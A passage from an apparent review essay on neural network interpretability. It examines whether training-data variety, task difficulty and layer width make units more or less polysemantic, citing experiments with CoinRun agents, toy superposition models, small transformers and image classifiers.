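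Only ViT-S and ViT-B can be compared by size. ViT-B is twice as wide and did better on both scores in the table, but its sparse autoencoder also had twice as many latents. The two models were nearly equal on a third measure, how well the descriptions matched the images. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and these results are for latents, which the researchers used because they considered the models' own units too polysemantic to compare fairly.

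A controlled test of size would train the same kind of vision transformer at several sizes on the same data and examine its units directly. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) proposes a similar comparison of three vision transformers with the same width but different depths. That would isolate the effect of depth, but testing the overcrowding argument requires widening the layers while keeping depth constant.

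## Variety in the training data

Replacing ImageNet with LAION changed the amount of data, its variety and the training objective at once. Video games make it easier to isolate variety, because a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. Researchers can train an agent for the same number of steps on a hundred levels or on a hundred thousand, which changes the variety of the data but not the amount.

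Hilton and colleagues used CoinRun, a game that OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced to measure how well agents cope with new situations. Each level has a randomly generated layout, and the agent has to avoid enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the far end. A convolutional network takes one image of the game at a time as input and outputs an action and a "value", its estimate of the agent's chance of success.

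### The two directions of the diversity hypothesis

According to the diversity hypothesis, a network usually learns interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. In the game CoinRun, small patterns of colour are low-level, objects such as coins and buzzsaws are mid-level, and the game's dynamics are high-level.

The "only if" direction means that interpretable features require varied training data. Hilton and colleagues argue that a network that can memorise its training levels does not need to learn general features.

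They are more cautious about the "if" direction, because variety isn't enough. A game could have thousands of different clouds in the background, but an agent doesn't need to detect them if they don't help it play well. They still expect this direction to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of variety is usually what stops a network from generalising.

The idea came from comparing layers of one network. The game's level generator randomises the placement of objects, and the third of the network's five convolutional layers had features for objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colours. The game's dynamics follow only a few simple rules, and later layers seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

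This fits the hypothesis, but early and late layers could be harder to understand for other reasons. The network's design also mattered. When Hilton and colleagues used 12 convolutional layers instead of five on the same game, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones.

### Agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. They took eight features from the third layer of each agent, and two researchers scored the features without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The scores depended on how consistently a feature focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

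Each average below combines four results, one from each researcher for each agent. The range gives the lowest and highest of the four.

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Range | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4–53% | 63.0% |
| 300 | 13% | 6–23% | 67.3% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10–21% | 74.2% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24–45% | 90.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54–90% | 97.5% |
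| 30,000 | 85% | 75–90% | 98.8% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70–96% | 99.3% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so those trained on few levels had learned to play those levels without learning the game in general. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The agent's value estimate rose smoothly as it moved through a level, which suggests that it had memorised how much time was left in the level.

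The apparent drop between 100 and 300 levels comes from a single score. One researcher scored one of the agents trained on 100 levels at 52.5%, while the other scored the same agent at 8.75%. Without the higher score, the average for 100 levels would be about 9%.

Interpretability and success on unseen levels both rose with the number of training levels, but not always together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by 11 points with no clear change in interpretability, so an agent can generalise somewhat better without its features becoming easier to understand. Between 10,000 and 30,000, interpretability rose by 17 points but success by only about one, partly because success was already close to 100%.

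Hilton and colleagues call these results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The researchers who scored the features could sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels, because its value changed so smoothly. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate it. The rise from about 14% to 84% is probably too large for these flaws to explain entirely, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

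Another problem is that the second scoring criterion favours agents that generalise. A channel that responds to only one kind of background object is monosemantic, but it would lose points if the agent used it to recognise a memorised level. Part of the link between generalisation and interpretability may therefore come from how the researchers defined interpretability.

### What the eight features were

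To get the eight features, Hilton and colleagues measured how much each of the layer's 32 channels contributed to the value at each position in the picture. They then reduced the 32 channels to eight combinations, which were the features, using non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by adding up a few simple patterns.

Most of these combinations were close to single channels, so the method mainly picked out the channels that mattered most for the value. The scores are therefore some evidence about the important channels, but little about the rest of the layer. A network could have eight clear features and still have two dozen highly polysemantic channels.

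Even a clear feature could respond to more than one thing. CoinRun shows the agent's speed as shaded squares in the top left corner of the image, and the coin-detecting feature also responded strongly to a white square there. Hilton and colleagues labelled another feature in the same layer "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Both features came from their main agent, which had trained on randomly generated levels.

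Sharing a channel between coins and speed probably does little harm, because coins never appear in the left half of the picture and the squares that show speed never move. Later layers can tell the two apart by position. If the game showed the squares in random places, they would sometimes appear where a coin could be, and training would favour separate channels more strongly. Variety could therefore reduce polysemanticity by making features that share a unit interfere more often, a mechanism that doesn't involve memorisation.

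### Visual variety and other tests in games

Hilton and colleagues also tried to make the agent's features clearer by adding low-level variety. Images optimised to activate a unit are often informative for ImageNet classifiers, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network they were shapeless clouds of colour. They retrained the agent on a version of the game whose objects had randomly generated pictures, and also tried adding noise to the pictures and, briefly, adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the optimised images.

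They suggest that the new pictures may not have required better vision, since an agent can still play CoinRun by recognising small arrangements of pixels. If so, variety matters only when it changes what the task requires. This is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any failure can be explained by saying that the data had the wrong kind of variety. Researchers could avoid this by first checking whether the added variety helps the agent play with pictures it has never seen, and only then examining its features. The clarity of optimised images is also an imperfect guide to polysemanticity, as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed.

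Another case from CoinRun suggests that varied layouts aren't always enough. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the game's reward, which is 10 when the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The networks made small errors on test data, but a linear probe couldn't accurately read the distance between the agent and the coin from their activations. The networks also predicted high rewards for random pixels, and predicted 724 for an image optimised for a high reward. Filan found similar problems in networks trained on similar environments.

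These results count against the "if" direction only if the data varied in the relevant way. The layouts differed between levels, but the moments when the agent reached the coin may have looked very similar, with the agent at the centre of the picture and the coin beside it. Filan also didn't vary the number of levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether more variety would have helped.

Normal CoinRun levels also don't vary the coin's position. Agents trained on them usually ignore a coin placed elsewhere and run to the end of the level. When researchers applied Hilton and colleagues' method to levels with randomly placed coins, coins appeared in several features, some of which also included buzzsaws or coloured ground. This shows that a feature's apparent meaning can depend on what the training levels never varied. It doesn't prove that the original coin feature had other meanings, because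 the method chose new combinations of channels for these levels.

No one seems to have published a study that repeats the main experiment in another game by varying the number of levels and rating the resulting features. Hilton and colleagues left open whether the hypothesis holds outside CoinRun.

### Storing examples instead of features

The "only if" direction assumes that networks with too little data memorise examples instead of learning general features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) illustrated this in a toy network in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They used the first network of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,000 equally important features and two dimensions. Each feature appeared in one in 1,000 examples, so an average example contained ten features. They scaled every example to the same length and trained the network on datasets of different sizes.

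With a small dataset, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the points representing whole training examples were evenly spaced around a circle. The network had given each example its own direction, as if the example were a single feature. With a large dataset, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest.

Two dimensions can hold many examples because the network receives only one at a time. Suppose that T examples have no features in common and lie evenly around a circle of radius r. Each example's reading is r² along its own direction and r² cos(360°/T) along a neighbour's. The network needs a bias that reduces the first reading to 1 and the second to 0. With five examples, r² is about 1.45 and the bias subtracts 0.45. With 100 examples, r² is about 507 and the bias subtracts 506. In principle, the network can therefore store any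 number of such examples, but more examples require larger weights and greater precision.

Between the two extremes, more data made the network worse at reconstructing new examples before making it better, a pattern known as double descent. Henighan and colleagues couldn't explain what the network was doing at these intermediate dataset sizes, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later traced part of the problem to training that had failed to find the best solution. With better training, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and learning general features gave a lower loss beyond that.

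Beyond about 1,000 examples, the network also began to memorise clusters of related examples instead of single ones. Two random examples share a feature about 1% of the time, so in a dataset of 1,000, each example shares a feature with about ten others. The network therefore could not store every example separately without interference.

Adam Jermyn, who repeated the experiment, looked at what determines when general features appear. Changing the strength of the training penalty on large weights didn't move the transition, which suggests that it doesn't happen because larger datasets need weights too large for the penalty to allow. Jermyn also found that networks trained on data with very different feature frequencies all learned general features once each feature had appeared about ten times, though the pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. This is consistent with a network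 needing to see each feature several times, in different combinations, to distinguish it from the features that accompany it.

A feature present in one example out of 1,000 appears ten times in about 10,000 examples. By 500,000 examples, where general features start to give the lowest training loss, it has appeared about 500 times. The networks in the earlier experiments therefore seem to have learned general features well before those features fit the training data better than memorising did.

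The pattern doesn't depend on the exact set-up. Marius Hobbhahn's *More findings on memorization and double descent* reproduced double descent with 1,000 features, each present in one example in 100. Henighan and colleagues report that Hobbhahn also found it with other measures of loss and with an added ReLU. Jermyn's version had the same regimes, but general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, for reasons nobody could identify.

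This is good evidence that a network can switch from storing examples to storing features, but Henighan and colleagues varied the amount of data, not its variety. All their datasets came from the same source, with the same 10,000 features at the same frequencies. A larger sample contains more combinations of features, so amount and variety are not completely separate. To isolate variety, one would keep the number of examples constant and change how many were distinct.

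Jermyn did something close to this by repeating individual examples. Two or three copies made no visible difference. But when one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four general features, in place of the fifth.

Switching to general features doesn't make the network monosemantic, though. Its two dimensions still hold five features in a pentagon, and, as in the original network, nothing aligns features with individual units. The experiment shows a change in what the network stores, but it doesn't show that the units become less polysemantic.

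### Variety and general rules

An experiment on small language models comes closer to changing only the variety of the data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the settings of GPT-2 small to complete short patterns. The model is given an example such as "dog cat cat", followed by "sun sea", and has to answer "sea". If the example is "dog cat dog", the answer is "sun". The real task uses arbitrary tokens in place of these words, so a general solution must recognise which earlier token the third one repeats.

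To check whether a model had learned this, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third token over many examples of each rule. They then took a new example, subtracted the average for its rule from its activations, and added the average for the other rule. If the model represents the rule separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other rule would give. The flip rate is the proportion of answers that switch.

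| What changed | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens limited to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The second row is the most informative about variety. Li and Webb restricted some tokens to one role during training, so that each appeared only as the first or only as the second item of a pattern. This removed combinations of token and role without removing any tokens. When every token was restricted, models could succeed by memorising each token's role. They scored almost perfectly on new patterns of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. Good performance on new examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the general rule. Similarly,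 the CoinRun agents improved on unseen levels before their features became clearer.

More training could sometimes make up for low variety. Models with 50 or 100 tokens at first generalised without representing the rule, but their flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after they had learned the task. The effect of restricting roles also appeared in simple networks without attention layers, so it isn't specific to transformers.

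These results support the idea that variety favours general features, but not the claim that general features get their own units. The flip rate depends on directions in the model's activations. Rotating those directions so that every unit carried a bit of every feature, and adjusting the later weights to match, would leave the flip rate unchanged.

### More variety also means more features

More varied data can also crowd a layer of fixed width, because the added features compete for the same units.

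Suppose a layer of 1,000 units learns 2,000 features from English text, 1,000 about English itself and 1,000 about topics that any language can discuss. If the training data also include nine other languages, each with 1,000 features of its own, there are 11,000 features worth representing, and the number of features per unit rises from 2 to 11.

The new features are also easy to combine in one unit. If all ten languages are equally common, each language's features appear a tenth as often as they would in data from that language alone. A Finnish feature and a Korean feature will hardly ever be present together, so a unit that responds to both causes few errors. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where rarer features led to more polysemantic neurons, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. If this also happens in real models, new features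 may first appear as weak secondary responses, which people miss when they look only at a unit's strongest activations.

The effect of variety may therefore depend on its kind. More CoinRun levels mean new arrangements of the same coins, enemies and walls, so separating these objects becomes more useful, but the agent has no new objects to detect. Restricting tokens to one role has the opposite effect, making it less useful to separate them without reducing the number to detect. More varied photographs or text usually contain new things as well as new combinations, so separating features becomes more useful, but more features compete for neurons. Even if the CoinRun result is correct, it may be weak evidence about a language model whose new data cover new subjects.

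*Revenge of Monosemanticity* includes a proof that helps estimate how much width new kinds of data require. The proof applies to data with K clusters, each with its own rule for the answer, and a network that starts with very small weights. Early in training, each neuron aligns with one cluster, chosen effectively at random. The probability that none of the m neurons aligns with a given cluster is then about e^(−m/K).

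A network with 345 neurons has at least a 95% chance of covering every cluster if the data has 50 clusters, but 500 clusters need about 4,600 neurons, or about 13 times as many. With only 345 neurons, about half of the 500 clusters would have no neuron of their own. However, the proof concerns the direction of a neuron's weights, and a neuron aligned with one cluster may still respond to others.

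The paper's experiments don't show what happens when neurons are scarce, because the networks had 4,096 neurons for at most 50 clusters, or more than 80 per cluster. In the ReLU networks, about 10% of active neurons were aligned with one cluster and got most of their activation from it when there were 25 clusters. That share was about 22% with 50 clusters, but the two experiments also arranged the clusters differently, so the increase isn't evidence that variety reduces polysemanticity.

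The closest experimental evidence for the opposing side comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). Its models learned to continue sequences generated by Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability that one symbol follows another. More chains meant more varied data. With few chains, the models relied mostly on a few neurons, whose outputs resembled the tables used in training. With more chains, activity spread over more neurons, and it took more of them to reconstruct the correct probabilities for the next symbol.

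In this case, neurons were easier to match to something in the data when the model relied on memorisation. According to the paper, a model could keep storing each table only if its number of neurons grew in proportion to the variety in the training data. With too few neurons, the model instead has to work out the probabilities from the sequence it is reading.

This doesn't prove that the neurons became more polysemantic. A neuron might track one clear property, such as how often a certain symbol has appeared so far, and contribute to many predictions. It would look polysemantic when compared with the memorised tables, even though it could be monosemantic with respect to the properties the model uses.

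### Varying the mixture in large models

No published study seems to have compared how polysemantic neurons are in large language models of the same size trained on datasets of equal size but different variety. Comparing Pythia models with different amounts of training shows the effect of more text from one source, not of a broader mixture.

The evidence for image classifiers is not much better. In *Network Dissection*, versions of AlexNet trained on scenes detected more concepts than versions trained on single objects, but the two groups also had different tasks. A clean comparison would keep the number of photos and classes the same and vary, for example, how many places and lighting conditions each class appears in.

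Such a study would also have to choose which inputs to test the units on, since *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* notes that whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends on the inputs. Suppose one model trains only on photographs of animals and another on photographs of everything, and both have a unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts. If researchers test each model on its own kind of data, the first model's unit will seem to respond only to cats. If they test both on photographs of everything, they will see that its unit also responds to car fronts, but they will be judging that model partly on objects it was never trained to distinguish. Reporting both results would show how much of any difference comes from the models and how much from the choice of test images.

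## Harder tasks and datasets

More varied data usually add both new kinds of input and new distinctions for a network to learn. Training one network on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and another on the same photographs labelled only "animal" or "not animal" would isolate the effect of the distinctions. Each label carries about ten bits of information with 1,000 classes and at most one bit with two.

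The overcrowding argument predicts more polysemantic units in the network with 1,000 classes. Distinguishing two classes may require only features such as fur and eyes, while distinguishing 1,000 also requires many others, such as ear shapes and coat patterns. If the easy task requires 500 features and the hard one 5,000, a layer of 1,000 units has half a feature per unit on the easy task and five on the hard one. Overcrowding would also explain why splitting neurons helped Kong and colleagues' image classifiers more when there were more classes.

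Some evidence supports the premise that finer labels add features. In the mathematical model of *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), a network trained on coarse labels learns the features shared by a class but can hardly detect those of its subclasses, while a network trained on fine labels learns both. In *Grafit* (2020), networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels spread the variation in their image representations more evenly across directions than networks trained with 20.

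The opposite prediction is that harder tasks make features easier to interpret, because they rule out some shortcuts. A network that only has to detect animals might do well by recognising grass, since animals often stand on it. Grass doesn't help to separate two breeds of dog photographed on similar lawns, so a network trained on breed labels needs features of the dogs themselves. Such features are more likely to work on other images and to make sense to people.

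The number of classes alone doesn't determine how much a network gains from learning general features. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes two ways of relabelling CIFAR-10. The first splits each of its ten classes into two random halves. The 20-class task is harder, but no general feature separates two random halves of the cat pictures, so a network can only memorise which half each picture belongs to. The second merges unrelated classes, such as airplanes and dogs. The output for that merged class is polysemantic by design, and training puts less pressure on the units that feed into it to distinguish airplanes from dogs.

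### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

In 2024, Cao and Yamins proposed a more general version of the argument about shortcuts, the contravariance principle, that easy tasks have many possible solutions and hard tasks have few. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies this to networks that learn several tasks at once, since fewer representations work for all the tasks than for only some. According to *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), the effect depends on whether the tasks together cover the underlying properties of the data, so adding many similar tasks might do little.

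If a task has few solutions, independently trained networks should find similar ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of this for individual units. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units that a layer must use to solve it. If two networks solve the task, and a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's both in this layer and in the next, then the units that the task uses must match one to one, apart from their scale. They match because ReLU puts a kink in a unit's response where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove the kink. If a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the units match.

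The theorem is a reason to expect hard tasks to determine what individual units respond to, instead of leaving features free to rotate. But matching units can still be polysemantic, as with Rosetta neurons. The guarantee is also strongest for networks with no spare units, and by the overcrowding argument, those are the networks where features should share units the most.

An older experiment suggests that shortcuts can even produce selective units. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks to sort patterns of 500 bits into ten classes. Patterns in the same class shared a block of ones, and their other bits were random. The researchers counted a hidden unit as selective if its activations for one class were all higher, or all lower, than for every other pattern.

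Networks with 500 or 1,000 hidden units had about 20 selective units each. This number fell when the researchers made the task harder by randomly setting some of the shared block's bits to zero, and it reached zero when they changed about 40% of the block. However, the measure detects only units that identify a whole class, so a unit that responded to one part of the block could be monosemantic without being counted.

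### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to estimate how many features a layer represents per neuron:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations.
2. Add up each latent's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the latent's share, pᵢ.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number of features, F = e^H.
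4. Divide F by the number of neurons.

F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy. For a layer with two neurons and four latents, it depends on the shares as follows:

| Shares of the four latents | Effective features | Effective features per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

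In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with one computed directly from the networks' weights. The estimate depends on the autoencoder's size and settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks under identical settings.

The count doesn't directly measure polysemanticity. In the last row of the table, four features still have to share two neurons even though the ratio is below 1, which Bereska and colleagues interpret as no superposition. The ratio also can't detect misaligned features, since "French" and "dog" would count as two features for two neurons with or without the 45-degree rotation.

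Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. Yet Marshall and Kirchner had earlier found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because networks store each feature in several neurons in case one is missing. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these copies use up capacity, leaving room for fewer features. If so, the number of features can fall while neurons become more polysemantic. But dropout's effect on neurons may vary. In Gale and colleagues' networks, the average number of selective units rose from 18 without dropout to 74 with 90% dropout.

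Bereska and colleagues found about 12 effective features in small transformers that reversed short sequences and about ten in those that sorted them. When they compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed and the features didn't go into superposition. They think the features were active on too many inputs to overlap. If they're right, a harder task would increase superposition only when the features it adds are active on fairly few inputs.

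The other experiment supports the argument about shortcuts. In a network that learned addition modulo 53, the effective number of features dropped sharply when the network began to solve new examples. Memorising apparently took more features than the general rule, so a task that makes memorisation harder could reduce crowding. This evidence comes from only one network and a very simple rule.

### Adversarial training on easy and hard tasks

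Bereska and colleagues used their count mainly to study adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had found that toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. If superposition causes the vulnerability, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested this with two, three, five or ten classes of small images, and with networks of different widths. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), the harder Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The effect depended on both the task and the network:

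- With two classes, adversarial training raised the effective number of features, to as much as double.
- With ten classes, it generally lowered the number, by up to 60%.
- In networks with a single hidden layer of only eight units, it lowered the number for every task. With 512 units, it raised the number even for ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 of normal width, the later layers gained up to four times as many effective features. At a quarter of that width, this gain disappeared.

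They conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense, while networks without it drop features. Fashion-MNIST also led to larger reductions than MNIST, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Some two-class networks had lower feature counts than three-class ones, which the explanation doesn't predict.

These results don't show that harder tasks increase or reduce superposition, because each one compares a network before and after adversarial training. If a two-class network goes from 20 to 40 effective features and a ten-class network goes from 200 to 80, the ten-class network still has twice as many. And if the two-class networks saw only images from two classes, the variety of the data changed along with the difficulty of the task.

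It is also unclear what the changes mean for individual units. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the human experiments had clearer synthetic images, but people could not predict its responses to photographs much better. Bereska and colleagues say that explaining why adversarially trained networks often seem more interpretable would require separate measures of interpretability.

### Number of classes and layer width

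An artificial task lets researchers add classes without changing a layer's width. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses inputs with one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into a narrow layer, then scores each class by projecting that layer's activations onto the class's direction.

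When the layer had one dimension per class, the class directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 of the researchers' attempts to fool the network with small changes to the input failed. With more classes than dimensions, the directions had to overlap and the network became vulnerable. In two dimensions, the share of inputs it classified correctly under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with 20.

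This supports the prediction that a layer of fixed width becomes more crowded when the network must make more distinctions. However, each new class adds its own group of inputs, so the data become more varied as well as harder to classify. The compressed layer also has no nonlinear function, so its units could all be polysemantic even when the class directions are perpendicular.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a narrow layer before the output. The table compares the average size of the overlap between two class directions, ignoring its sign, with the average for random directions:

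| Classes | Width | Trained network | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Overlap fell as the layer widened and was lower than for random directions, but it didn't reach zero when width equalled the number of classes. A classifier only compares scores, so it can benefit from class directions that point as far from one another as possible. With ten classes, every pair of directions would then have an overlap of −1/9, or about −0.11, close to the measured size of 0.12, so the remaining overlap needn't mean that the layer was too narrow. With 100 classes, the overlap would be only about −0.01, which doesn't explain the measured 0.06. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also tended to have closer directions, which may account for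 some of the rest.

A network can crowd its classes into a small part of a layer even when the layer is wide. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without the narrow layer, giving them 384 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes. As they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6.

### Coarse and fine labels on the same images

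Few studies change only the labels while keeping the images and architecture the same, and none seems to have measured how polysemantic the units are. In the most thorough, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet with 2 to 64 coarse classes and compared them with networks that had the same architecture and training procedure but the usual 1,000 classes.

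Mehta and Bonner made the coarse labels by finding the directions in which a trained network's representations of the images varied most, then splitting the images at the middle of each direction. Three splits give eight classes. Networks trained on as few as eight classes resembled activity in the higher visual areas of human and macaque brains at least as closely as the 1,000-class networks did. They also matched people's judgments of which objects are similar more closely, even when trained on only about 1% of the images.

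A network therefore doesn't need to learn fine distinctions to represent images in a way that resembles human vision, and the kind of distinction matters more than how fine it is. Training on eight classes based on whether objects are natural, large and found indoors also worked well, while training on classes based on raw pixels made networks resemble the brain's higher visual areas less than an untrained network did. This counts against the idea that harder tasks always produce more human-like features.

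Mehta and Bonner measured which images produce similar patterns of activation across a whole layer. These similarities can be about the same whether each feature has its own unit or is spread over many, so their results don't show which labels produce fewer polysemantic units.

Other controlled comparisons mostly measure accuracy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compares convolutional networks that differ only in having two or eight outputs. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), networks trained on fine labels did up to 2.78% better at telling two broad groups apart, even when the groups mixed animals and vehicles. Finer labels can evidently teach a network something useful for a coarse task, but that could happen whether its units are monosemantic or polysemantic.

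*Network Dissection* examines units, but its scene and object networks were trained on different images and different labels. Training on Places365, which has 365 classes, led to more concept detectors than training on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent the concepts a task requires, and a task with fewer classes can require more concepts. The number of classes is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the images also differ.

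Mehta and Bonner plan to release their networks, which would allow a better test. Researchers could show the same images to the coarse and fine networks and compare the share of monosemantic units in each layer. They would need to count by both broad category and species, since using only one could favour one of the networks. Repeating the comparison at several widths would show whether any disadvantage of fine labels disappears in wider layers.

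Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether ImageNet classifiers have clearer units because of the difficulty of the task, the variety of the photographs or the design of the networks. The evidence also doesn't show whether a harder task would make a given network's units more or less polysemantic.
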